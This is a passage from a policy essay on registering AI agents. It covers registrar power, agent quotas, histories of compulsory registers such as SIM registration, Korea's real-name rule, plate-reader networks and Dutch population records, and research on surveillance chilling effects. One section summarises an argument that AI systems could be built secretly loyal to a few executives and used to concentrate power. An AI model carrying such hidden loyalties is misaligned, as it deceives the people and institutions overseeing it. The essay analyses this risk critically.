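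A registrar that also supplies agents has further power over its customers. According to *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026), whoever ships an agent can shape its defaults and determine which services its users find. The paper argues that users must be able to switch providers without losing their personal state, roughly what the agent has learned about them. Some registry systems also support trust scores. If a score can't move with the agent, a tenant who changes registrar may find her long-serving agent distrusted at checkpoints as if it were new.

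The state can also order a private registrar to suspend somebody. It then coerces that person through a company whose terms of service may give them no right to an explanation.

### Who could run a million agents

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this restraint in three ways. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them alone. Executives at an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to them. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This last danger can remain even when many people have access to a model, if only a few have enough computing power to get the best results from it.

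Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies of an AI one company could run. They cite a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ calculations per second available by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, all working around the clock. They find the upper end more plausible. The range covers a factor of 10,000, so the estimate gives reason to expect a very large workforce but leaves its size highly uncertain.

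A rule about who may run many agents would affect who can act without other people's cooperation. A state that capped everyone's agents but its own would be moving towards the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues fear, while a cap that also applied to the government and the largest AI companies would work against it. Davidson and colleagues recommend telling several independent parties who uses powerful AI, for what and with how much computing power, especially in military work and AI research. That would require records of the largest users, but not of every household.

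Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and it relies on reasoning, invented scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. It does not show that agent registries make coups more likely. A registrar with a complete list of agents but no exceptional AI of its own could not do most of what they describe. It could still suspend the tenants' agents, because that requires only the list and cooperative checkpoints.

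### An equal quota for everyone

Supporters of a cap can reply that having no cap also gives power to whoever can pay for the most agents. Suppose running one agent around the clock costs $100 a month. The landlord's company spends $100,000 a month and runs 1,000 agents. The 240 striking households spend $10 a month each and run 24 between them, so the company has about 42 agents for each of theirs.

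Now suppose that everyone may run five agents and that companies get no places of their own, so they must use their employees' places. With 40 employees, the company can run only 200 agents. Its advantage falls from about 42 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and nobody has to judge who deserves more agents.

The tenants, however, still have only 24 agents, because they can't afford to run the 1,200 or more that the quota entitles them to. If public money paid for one agent per household, they would have 264, more than the company has. A quota takes agents away from people who can pay for many, but people who can't pay gain none unless someone else pays for them.

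The company could also get back to 1,000 agents by renting 800 places from people who don't use theirs. Those people would have some extra income, but the tenants would be no stronger. The registrar could forbid renting, but would then have to check whose work each agent was doing, and so look more closely at what people delegate. The company could also run each of its 200 agents on a far more capable model, unless the quota limited computing power instead of the number of agents.

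It isn't clear how often having more agents decides the outcome. A tenant who has to answer an eviction notice needs one competent agent, and her answer is no worse if the landlord has a thousand. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and consultants. If agents become cheap, that could happen without a cap. Numbers matter more when people compete for something scarce. If the landlord's agents book every appointment at the housing office, the tenants can't get one, however good their agents are.

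The supporters of an equal quota are right if power depends mainly on having more agents than others, the limit also binds governments and large companies, nobody can rent places, and people can afford to use their own. The critics are right if people can't practically manage without their agents, and the registrar can suspend those agents long before anyone independent hears an appeal and can exempt its own.

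Both sets of conditions could hold in the same country. Every household might have five places that nobody could sell or take away, and the registrar could still suspend all the agents of the 240 households on strike. The registrar would already have those households on a list, because it would need one to enforce the equal quota.

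## What happened with earlier compulsory registers

In the hypothetical rent strike, the registrar misused a list it needed for an honest purpose. Governments have made people register for centuries, and there is a record of what followed. Function creep means using a register for purposes beyond its original one.

The best-known registers are those that went wrong, so a list of famous cases would make registers look more dangerous than they are. In each case below, the law required nearly everyone in some group to register, or a government planned to pool such records. The cases include company registers, which have done little harm, and SIM-card registers, which critics usually call ineffective. The cases are still not a random sample, because journalists and researchers mostly study registers that cause trouble.

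### SIM cards

In most countries, people must prove who they are to buy a prepaid SIM card. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, 157 governments required this in some form by early 2021. They mostly cite crime and terrorism as the reason. A SIM register ties something people use every day to a named holder, and an unregistered card gets no service, much as an unregistered agent would be refused at a checkpoint. Some countries also limit how many SIM cards a person can hold, and India allows most people nine.

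Nobody has shown that mandatory SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, found no evidence that it does in either *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) or *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016). Operators have a reason to be sceptical, because they pay for the checks and lose customers who lack documents. But *Missed connections*, a law journal article, also reports that almost every country with such a rule justifies it by security or policing, and that none has offered evidence that it helps. Privacy International reports that the European Commission asked member states for evidence in 2012 and saw no benefit to criminal investigations or the common market in a single EU approach. That conclusion leaves open whether any national register has helped the police.

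Many things affect crime, so a register's effect would be hard to detect if it were small, and a register might help police solve crimes without making them rarer. But it can fail if criminals use cards registered to strangers, because the police then start with the wrong name. In Pakistan, according to Privacy International's *SIM card registration*, compulsory registration led to a black market in unregistered cards and a rise in identity fraud. Mexico repealed its 2009 registration law after three years.

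Police access was the purpose here from the start, so it makes little sense to ask how long function creep took. The more useful lesson for an agent registry is that a register can be nearly complete on paper while the people it was meant to catch use other people's entries.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea came close to running an experiment on compulsory identification online. In 2005 a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were hounding her. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that people blamed several later celebrity suicides on malicious comments. Politicians from both sides thought people would behave better if the authorities could trace them. A first real-name law covered election websites in 2005, and a general rule took effect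 in July 2007.

Commenters could post under a nickname, but they first had to give the website their real name and resident registration number (a national identity number). A credit rating agency usually confirmed that the two matched. The website had to keep these details until six months after it took the comment down, so if a comment stayed up, it kept them indefinitely.

The Constitutional Court of Korea's decision *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1* (2012) counts 35 websites under the rule in 2007 and 37 in 2008. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for any kind of site, and the number rose to 153. By 2011 it was 146. The regulator exempted blogs, social networks and members-only sites, which it regarded as private.

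### Whether Koreans became more polite

The best evidence for the rule comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). They compared two million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames with posts from a newspaper's forum where people already used their real names. On the nickname forum, the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same weeks a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. If the share would otherwise have risen by the same 0.73 points in 2007, the law lowered it by about 2.2 points. On the newspaper's forum the share barely changed, from 4.66% to 4.71%, as we would expect if the law worked by making people easier to identify.

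But most large websites already checked identities at sign-up, and existing members did not have to do anything when the law came in. The law may have made those members more aware that they could be traced, without making them any easier to trace. Some of the drop, which lasted at least six months, may therefore have been due to publicity.

Cho and Kim's results for individuals also conflict with their totals. More than half of the drop in the number of posts with swear words came from heavy users, who posted more than 15 times a month. Yet among people who had sworn before the law, light users became less likely to swear again and heavy users became more likely to. Perhaps some of the rudest heavy users left and politer ones replaced them.

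A later comparison suggests the opposite. In December 2011 the regulator announced that the rule would end, and some news sites stopped applying it immediately. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of spring 2012. On the five sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained abusive words, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

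This comparison doesn't establish that identity checks make people ruder, which would be a surprising effect. The sites chose whether to keep checking identities, and they attracted different people. People who posted at least ten comments in the fortnight wrote 48% of the comments on the sites that checked and 21% on the others. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote and still found more abuse under the law, but no such adjustment can rule out the possibility that five newspapers had angrier readers.

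Cho and Kwon also found that 10.7% of comments were abusive among people who signed in with a social media account, which let other readers see their profile, compared with 17.0% among everyone else. Being visible to other readers may restrain people more than being traceable by the police. The difference may also arise because people who intend to be abusive avoid signing in that way.

The regulator's own research also found little effect. Poynter (2012) relays a report that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, and the court noted that the research the regulator submitted showed no significant drop in insults or defamation. The rule probably made one forum somewhat more polite for at least several months, but nobody has shown a lasting effect across Korean websites.

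The effect on how much people wrote was also small or brief. Cho and Kim found that posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 a day to 388 in the three weeks after the law, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months the forum had more posts than before, which Cho and Kim attribute mainly to political events. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* reports a short-term fall in comments on Daum, a large portal.

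### The data breach and the ruling

In the summer of 2011, four years after South Korea's general real-name rule took effect, hackers allegedly stole personal details from SK Communications, which ran the popular websites Cyworld and Nate. The theft reportedly affected 35 million people in a country of about 50 million. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. The law can't have been the only cause, since large websites were already collecting identity numbers before 2007, but it obliged them to keep such records. The breach did not require any official to abuse the register.

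The court struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. The challengers were three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites, and Media Today, an online newspaper that objected to checking its readers' identities. All the judges agreed that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but that the state could pursue it less intrusively, because police could often trace offenders through their internet addresses and websites could take posts down. Someone determined to hide could evade the identity check by using a stranger's identity number as easily as they could evade tracing by using a stranger's computer.

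The judges said the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". They pointed out that Koreans could move to foreign websites or exempt social networks. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not comment. The regulator used estimates of daily visitors to choose which sites to cover, but there was no clear way to count repeat visits or visits from abroad. The judges also saw a significant risk that police would use the stored identities beyond their original purpose, but they cited no cases of this.

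The court did allow some compulsory identification, upholding identity checks for phone contracts in *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019).

### Number plates and automatic readers

American states began to require number plates in the early 1900s, mainly to identify a car's owner after an accident or a crime. For most of the century, plates were of little use for tracking where owners went, because somebody had to see the car and write the number down. Cameras that could read plates automatically removed that limit, and the states did not have to change who registered or what they registered.

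The largest network in the recent dispute belongs to Flock Safety, which three Georgia Tech graduates founded in 2017. Dodds writes in *Inside the AI surveillance firm whose data is being fed to ICE* that the company pitched itself to towns as a way to cut crime. Flock now has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Each camera records a passing car's plate, appearance, location and time. Software compares the plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for, as Maass (2026) explains in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*. Police can also search the stored records, often including those from far outside their own area.

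The cameras do help solve crimes. Police credit them with finding stolen cars and locating the body of the man suspected of a shooting at Brown University. These cases don't show how much crime the cameras prevent.

Few towns seem to have understood how many people could search their records. In January 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, searched the city's own data 454 times for about 70 investigations. ABC15 obtained that month's log of searches by outside agencies for *Your car is being tracked by Flock cameras* (2026). It had nearly 40,000 entries, about 88 for each local search. Many of those officers probably had no interest in Chandler, since one nationwide search can cover every town that shares its data. But the log ran to more than 500 pages, which is a lot for a city to check.

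Immigration enforcement was the new use that caused the most anger. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that many city officials learned only afterwards that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their data. Flock says each customer decides whom to share its data with, but a local officer can still search on behalf of someone else. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, says in a report that New York police did this for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

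Individual officers have also misused the records. *The Washington Post* counted nearly 50 who had been charged or accused, many of whom were trying to track partners, former partners or relatives, The Spokesman-Review reports. Savannah, Georgia, fired four officers and two civilian employees in August 2026 after an auditing tool flagged their searches. The total is small given that there are thousands of police agencies, but it includes only people who were caught. The Savannah case also shows that logging who searches a register can protect the people in it.

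Out-of-date entries did harm too. Police in Wisconsin stopped a woman at gunpoint because an employee had failed to remove an old alert about her car. Flock says people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts, which leaves out unreported errors. An agent registry would face a similar problem with agents that have stopped running or that the registrar has cleared.

Public pressure has had some effect. More than 50 agencies or communities cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras in the first eight months of 2026. In August Flock recommended that police keep records for seven days instead of 30, though the American Civil Liberties Union wants a limit of 48 hours. Flock is also adding a way for towns to block searches for immigration enforcement. Towns could respond like this because each had its own contract, but residents of a country with one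 national registry would have no local contract to cancel.

### American tax and health records

Taxpayers in the United States have to give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their addresses. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax records under President Nixon, Congress restricted how the IRS could share them. The law still allows some disclosure for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, if the requesting agency meets certain conditions.

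In July 2025 the IRS began processing a request from ICE for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. ICE was supposed to supply an address for each person so that the IRS could confirm it had the right one. According to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026), the IRS accepted any five or nine digits in the address field, even when they weren't a real postcode. The IRS handed over 47,289 records, about 3.7% of those requested, before a judge stopped it.

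In February 2026 a federal appeals panel refused to block the sharing in a separate case. The judges held that the law permits the IRS to give out addresses in response to a valid request, as FedScoop reports in *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. On 8 September another panel of the same court upheld the block in the first case because the requests had not been valid and nobody had reviewed them individually. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges' view that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". The two decisions are compatible because the law lets the IRS share some addresses for criminal investigations, but not by matching more than a million names in bulk without checking the requests.

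Something similar happened with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 the health department gave immigration authorities personal data on millions of people in a few states. A July agreement then let the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, view the records of all 77 million enrolees. The government announced neither step, as The Independent reports in *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*.

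A judge blocked the health department from sharing Medicaid data with ICE in August 2025, then partly allowed it from January 2026. The department may now give ICE basic details, such as addresses, of people living in the country illegally. For the 22 states that sued, it may not share medical details or records of citizens and legal immigrants. Limits like these are hard to enforce once the data has moved. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that, according to court filings in July 2026, Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which passed it to the data analytics company Palantir. *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Law360) reports that by September the judge was unsure how his order applied to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection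 from deportation, and that he told the states and the government to agree on its scope.

Both registers largely do the jobs they were set up for, collecting taxes and paying for care through Medicaid. That is partly why they were so useful to ICE, since people can't easily avoid either one and have good reasons to keep their addresses up to date.

### Estonia's plan to pool eleven registers

Estonia tried to set the conditions for a new use of its registers in advance. In 2025 its finance ministry proposed a bill to create a data warehouse that would let the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, combine data from 11 registers and search for suspicious patterns. One such pattern might be a company that has €100,000 in transactions and owes value-added tax but has filed no returns. The unit could already obtain the data, but the bill would let it analyse all of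 it together by computer.

Data would arrive under pseudonyms, and officials could identify someone only if they suspected money laundering and two independent people approved. ERR News' *New law enables mass data warehouse use, raising privacy concerns* reports that, despite these safeguards, the bill's drafters called the likelihood of leaks and wrong conclusions "moderate". Parliament passed the bill at its first reading on 20 May 2025.

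The bill shows that a government can propose a new use for old registers without collecting new data, though a bill can't show how well safeguards work in practice. Someone may not have objected to giving one register her employees' details and another her customs declarations, but the combined records might make her look like a criminal. An agent registry would be an attractive twelfth source because it could show when a company's agents were busy, even if the company reported no business.

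### The Dutch population register

The worst known case is the Netherlands under German occupation. Since 1850, Dutch municipalities had kept population registers for ordinary administration that included each person's religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Officials could check the municipal records for people who had not registered. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of inspecting the registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

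Roughly three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed some of its records, but by then the deportations had been under way for eight months.

Historians agree that the register helped the persecutors but dispute how much of the death toll it explains. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who have studied the misuse of population data, call the Netherlands one of the clearest examples of a registration system aiding genocide. Marnix Croes points out that survival rates varied considerably between Dutch localities. The whole country had the same kind of register, so the register alone can't explain those differences. Croes suggests that one factor was how ferociously local police units hunted people. Other historians stress the strong position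 of the SS in the Netherlands, the obedience of Dutch officials and the shortage of hiding places when deportations began.

Comparison with other countries doesn't settle how much the Dutch register contributed to the death toll. The occupiers also made Jews register in Belgium and in the Paris region, where French police used the resulting card file in the round-ups, but a much larger share survived there than in the Netherlands. A complete register may have made persecution faster without being enough to cause it. The Dutch case supports the claim that a field that seems harmless to one government, such as religion, can become lethal under another, but not the broader claim that registration leads to atrocity.

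### Company registers

Britain has required companies to register since 1844. The register is meant to let people find out whom they are dealing with, and in return a registered company can protect its owners from its debts. Coverage is nearly complete, because a company doesn't legally exist until it registers. Accuracy has been worse. For most of its history the registry accepted what people filed without checking their identity, and it began requiring identity checks for directors only in November 2025.

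The public register of company directors has led to some harm. Around 2000, animal rights activists used directors' home addresses to harass people connected with Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company. From 2002, the government let directors at risk hide their addresses, and from 2009 directors could list a business address on the public register instead.

Several features probably explain why there hasn't been more. The register describes businesses and contains little about anyone's private life, so it lists who runs a bakery but not who bought bread there. The registrar has little discretion to reject a company that fills in the forms properly. Anyone can read most of the entries, so the state gains little advantage over citizens by holding them. The register's purpose is also broad enough to cover most new uses. A journalist who traces a politician's shell companies is using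 it as intended, whereas a similar search of tax records would be a scandal.

A registry of A-corps, the AI-run companies proposed in *How to Count AIs*, might be similar. A registry that enforced a cap on agents would lose most of these protections, because it would record how many agents each person ran, and few people would want that number to be public.

### How long the new uses took

SIM card registration and the Korean rule provide no useful date for function creep, because tracing people was part of their purpose. Function creep can be dated for the other registers, but the dates show no steady rate.

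| Record | Starting point | New use | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's plate records | Company founded in 2017 | Immigration searches, by 2025 | 8 years |
| US tax records | Confidentiality law of 1976 | Bulk address requests from ICE, 2025 | 49 years |
| Medicaid records | Programme created in 1965 | Bulk sharing with immigration authorities, 2025 | 60 years |
| Dutch population registers | National system from 1850 | Identifying Jews for the occupier, 1941 | 91 years |
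| British company register | Law of 1844 | Harassment of directors at home, around 2000 | Over 150 years |

These gaps mostly reflect how long it took before somebody both wanted the data for another purpose and could get it. The change came with an invasion in the Netherlands and with a new government's immigration policy in the United States, where cheap cameras also played a part in the case of number plates. Decades of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence of what the next government will do. The three American cases shouldn't count as independent warnings, because the same policy led to all of them.

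### What carries over to agent registries

Cases like these can show that misuse is possible, but not how often it happens. Suppose a country has 500 compulsory registers and officials have badly misused ten of them, or 2%. If researchers study all ten and only ten of the others, half the registers in the literature will be badly misused ones. Nobody seems to have the full list of compulsory registers needed to work out the true rate.

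The old registers also held different data. A population register records facts that change slowly, such as an address or a religion. An agent registry with start and stop times and checkpoint logs would track activity, much as automatic readers track cars by their number plates. Those readers became widespread about a century after the plates appeared, but checkpoints for agents would probably arrive with the registry, because people would have little reason to register without them.

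In other ways, an agent registry could be less revealing than its predecessors. Korean websites stored national identity numbers, and the IRS stores home addresses, but a registrar who only counted agents could collect less personal information. None of these cases tested such a design, so their failures aren't evidence against it.

The historical record also shows much more about what registrars and others learned than about what registrars could stop people from doing. A phone company can disconnect an unregistered SIM card, and the Korean rule kept some people from commenting. But none of these registers limited the total number of entries, so no registrar had to decide who would give up a place to make room for someone else. The record therefore offers almost no evidence about that power.

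## How people behave when they know they are recorded

Most of the harm in those earlier cases came from people using a register against those listed in it. But a register can also affect people whose entries nobody reads, if they give up lawful activities to avoid leaving a record. Researchers call this a chilling effect. In the rent strike, for instance, some tenants might never have let their agents contact the association, even if the registrar had suspended no one.

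Penney (2022) discusses three explanations for why people change their behavior when they know they are recorded. They may fear the law, fear that others will learn private things about them, or conform to social norms when they feel watched. The remedy depends on the explanation. A ban on police access should reassure people who fear the law, and leaving names out of the registry should help those who fear exposure. Neither measure would do much for people who conform because they feel watched.

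A chilling effect depends on what people believe about a register, which may have little to do with how the registrar behaves. Many people could avoid using agents because they distrust an honest registrar, and people would not be deterred by spying they didn't know about.

How much people lose when they stop using an agent also depends on their alternatives. The plumber could fill in her tax return by hand, but a tenant who can't read the language of her lease may have no substitute for an agent that can. If she stops using it, she may never claim a repair she is entitled to.

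### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. PRISM had been running for years, so researchers could study how people's behaviour changed when they found out about it.

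Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average traffic fell 19%, from 2.78 million views a month before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards. After adjusting for the earlier trend and for Wikipedia's total traffic, he estimated an immediate drop of almost 30%.

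Penney's evidence for a lasting drop in traffic to the 48 articles depends on 14 months of data and on leaving out the article on Hamas. That article had about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, but averaged only 72,000 in other months. With it included, traffic fell in June 2013 and then grew at about the same rate as before. Without it, the immediate drop is just under 20%, and growth of about 30,000 views a month turns into a decline of about 33,000. Penney had a good reason to leave it out, since the spikes had nothing to do with surveillance.

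He also compared the 31 most sensitive articles with 25 articles about security agencies. The sensitive ones lost more than a quarter of their views at once, while the others barely changed, so a general decline in Wikipedia's popularity can't explain the result. But news about the NSA may have drawn readers to the articles about security agencies and hidden a fall there. Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, in which case part of the drop in views of the sensitive articles was a return to normal.

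To check that the subjects were sensitive, Penney had 415 people rate them. Among other things, they rated how likely they were to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that people would avoid the subjects, but the average is slightly below the midpoint of 3.

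### Searches on Google

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, uses weekly Google data for 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries. Some terms came from a Homeland Security list, some were embarrassing but of no interest to the government, and 50 were among Google's top searches of the year. Almost 6,000 people each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government.

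After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, on an index that averaged 13. In the United States they fell by about three. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they repeated a version of the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, so the usual summer lull doesn't explain the result.

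The comparison terms may be biased, because Google compiled its list of top searches in December 2013 and probably included subjects that became popular in the second half of that year. Searches for those subjects would have risen after June even if Snowden had leaked nothing, which would make the sensitive terms appear to have fallen by comparison. The 2012 test wouldn't reveal this, because there was no reason for searches about late-2013 news to surge a year earlier.

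The raters also didn't consider most of the terms dangerous. Even the Homeland Security terms, which included "agriculture" and "symptoms", averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for risk of trouble with the government. Terms rated "above average" were therefore often still rated as low risk.

Estimates of the effect's size vary. Marthews and Tucker put it at roughly 10% in their introduction, but two points out of 13 is about 15%. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that Penney put the fall in earlier Google studies at 5% and described it as short-lived. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014), commenting on research that used the same kind of Google data, called the change small but definite and said it appeared only in the United States. It also called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Google doesn't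 publish the number of searches behind its index, so outsiders can't tell how many people changed what they looked up.

### Experiments on speaking out

Studies like these can't fully rule out that something else changed in June 2013. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who is told about the surveillance. Wayne State's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes one that Stoycheff ran in January 2015 with 255 American adults. They saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own. A random 121 of them also saw three reminders that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities.

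On average, the reminder didn't change how willing people were to speak out. It didn't generally silence people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, either. Stoycheff found a chilling effect only among people who saw the reminder and considered surveillance justified. In that group, those who felt they were in the minority were less willing to speak out.

This is weak evidence. An effect that appears only in a particular combination of three factors may well be due to chance in a sample of 255. Stoycheff also showed people the reminder before asking them whether surveillance was justified, which could have influenced their answers. Nobody posted anything, so the study measured what people expected to do. An older survey by Krueger found the opposite pattern, with people who held minority opinions and thought the government was monitoring them being more politically active online,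 though activists may be the people most likely to suspect that someone is watching.

Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a larger experiment and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. Over six weeks they prompted 827 people 19 times and randomly showed them accounts of how organisations monitor people through their digital traces. Reading these accounts made people less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online, but people can still do things they feel less comfortable doing.

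### What people say and what they do

Surveys after the disclosures suggested that many people had changed their habits. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17% said they had changed their use of search engines this much. In a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves, although members who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

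Records of what people did online show much less concern. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, followed American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014. In the week after Snowden's first disclosures, the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, compared with a rise of 1.5 points for the royal baby on the day Prince George was born. Tor, which hides what people do online, gained at most 15,000 American users, and its use was significantly higher only from the third week to the fifth. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth week.

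These results don't contradict Penney's, because they measure whether people took an interest in privacy or tried to protect it. Someone can stop reading about dirty bombs without installing Tor, which takes more effort. But the results make it less likely that the public stayed worried for long.

Other evidence also points to brief effects. In March 2012 Google began combining each user's data across its services. Searches on sensitive subjects, especially health, then appear to have fallen by 3–7% relative to popular neutral searches, but only for a month or two. The number of posts on the South Korean forum also soon recovered after the real-name law. Penney's estimate without the Hamas article is the main evidence for a lasting decline.

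An average can also hide larger effects on some people. Citizen Lab's *Jon Penney on the Chilling Effects of Online Surveillance* (2017) describes Penney's later research on who censors themselves, which covered more than 1,200 internet users. He wrote in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) that women and young people may be affected more than others.

### Chatbots and opinions about registries

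People may treat a conversational AI system differently from a search box. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented itself as either familiar or a stranger and asked people for facts or feelings. Several participants preferred to talk about their feelings and found the factual questions less personal. In one group, how intrusive the chatbot seemed depended on which kind of question came first. People's comfort may therefore depend on how a system asks for information as well as on what happens to the information later. But the experiment concerned conversation, and people may be more cautious with an agent that can act on what they tell it.

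Asking people whether they support an agent registry would not reveal whether the registry would change their behaviour. In a July 2013 Pew survey that Marthews and Tucker cite, 50% of Americans approved of the surveillance programmes and 44% disapproved, yet sensitive searches seem to have fallen. If Stoycheff's result is right, some of the people who say less under surveillance consider it justified.

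The answers would also depend heavily on the wording. After the disclosures, about 40% of Americans thought the government was justified in monitoring ordinary citizens, but over 80% thought it should monitor terrorism suspects. People might picture automated scam calls if asked about registering "AI agents", but their own tax returns if asked about registering "the agents you use". A useful question would state who keeps the register, what it records, who can read it, and whether unregistered agents can still work.

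### An experiment with agent users

Researchers could test the effect on delegation by giving several thousand people the same agent for a year and, after two months, randomly dividing them into three groups. In the first group, agents would run without registration. In the second, each agent would have a registry entry under a number that only the registrar could trace to its owner. In the third, the entry would show the owner's name. Everyone would fill in a form of the same length, and all the agents would work at the same speed, so that paperwork and delays couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

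The main outcome would be how many lawful but sensitive tasks people delegated to agents, such as asking about an illness, dealing with debts or contacting a trade union. Ordinary errands would be the comparison. Suppose people without registration delegated 4 sensitive tasks a month, those registered by number 3.8 and those registered by name 3.2. Registration by name would then reduce delegation by 0.8 tasks a month, and using numbers instead would avoid three-quarters of that reduction. If both registered groups delegated 3.2, replacing names with numbers would make no difference.

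The sample would have to be large because people use agents so differently. If people averaged 4 tasks a month with a standard deviation of 6, researchers would need about 3,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall at the usual 5% significance level. Adjusting for each person's use in the first two months could reduce this to about 1,800 per group, if the correlation with later use were 0.7. An experiment the size of Stoycheff's would reliably detect only a fall of about half or more.

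Counting sensitive tasks also means recording them, which could itself discourage people from giving them to an agent. The agent could sort tasks into categories on the owner's device and send the researchers only monthly totals with random noise added. Even so, people in the unregistered group would know the researchers were counting, and might also avoid sensitive tasks. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of registration.

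Researchers would also need to ask what people did instead. Someone who stops delegating a task may do it by hand, use an unregistered agent or give up on it. The activity itself stops only in the last case. Following people for the full year would show whether they returned to their old habits once registration became routine.

The hardest part of studying this experimentally would be making the registry realistic. People may not mind a registry that a university keeps for a study, and those who fear registration most may refuse to take part. A government that had already decided to set up a registry could avoid both problems by introducing it first in randomly chosen towns. This would also let researchers measure effects on groups, since a tenant may hesitate to join a rent strike if all her neighbours' agents leave records too.

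## What agent registries record in 2026

No government can yet run that experiment. By late November 2026, Estonia's cabinet had approved a bill for an agent register, China had issued its first 2,000 or so identity codes for agents, and Singapore had a demonstration and a proposal from a member of parliament. Several companies also keep lists of agents or operators they recognise. None of these schemes caps the total number of agents, although Estonia would limit how many each person can register.

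### Estonia's plan, from June to November

Estonians log in to public services and sign documents with a state-backed digital identity, using an ID card with PIN codes or a phone app such as Smart-ID. Some people already let AI agents use their digital identity. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident (a foreigner with access to Estonia's digital services) who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax board and manage his bank accounts, stepping in only occasionally to enter a Smart-ID code. The tax board may be unable to tell his actions from Claude's.

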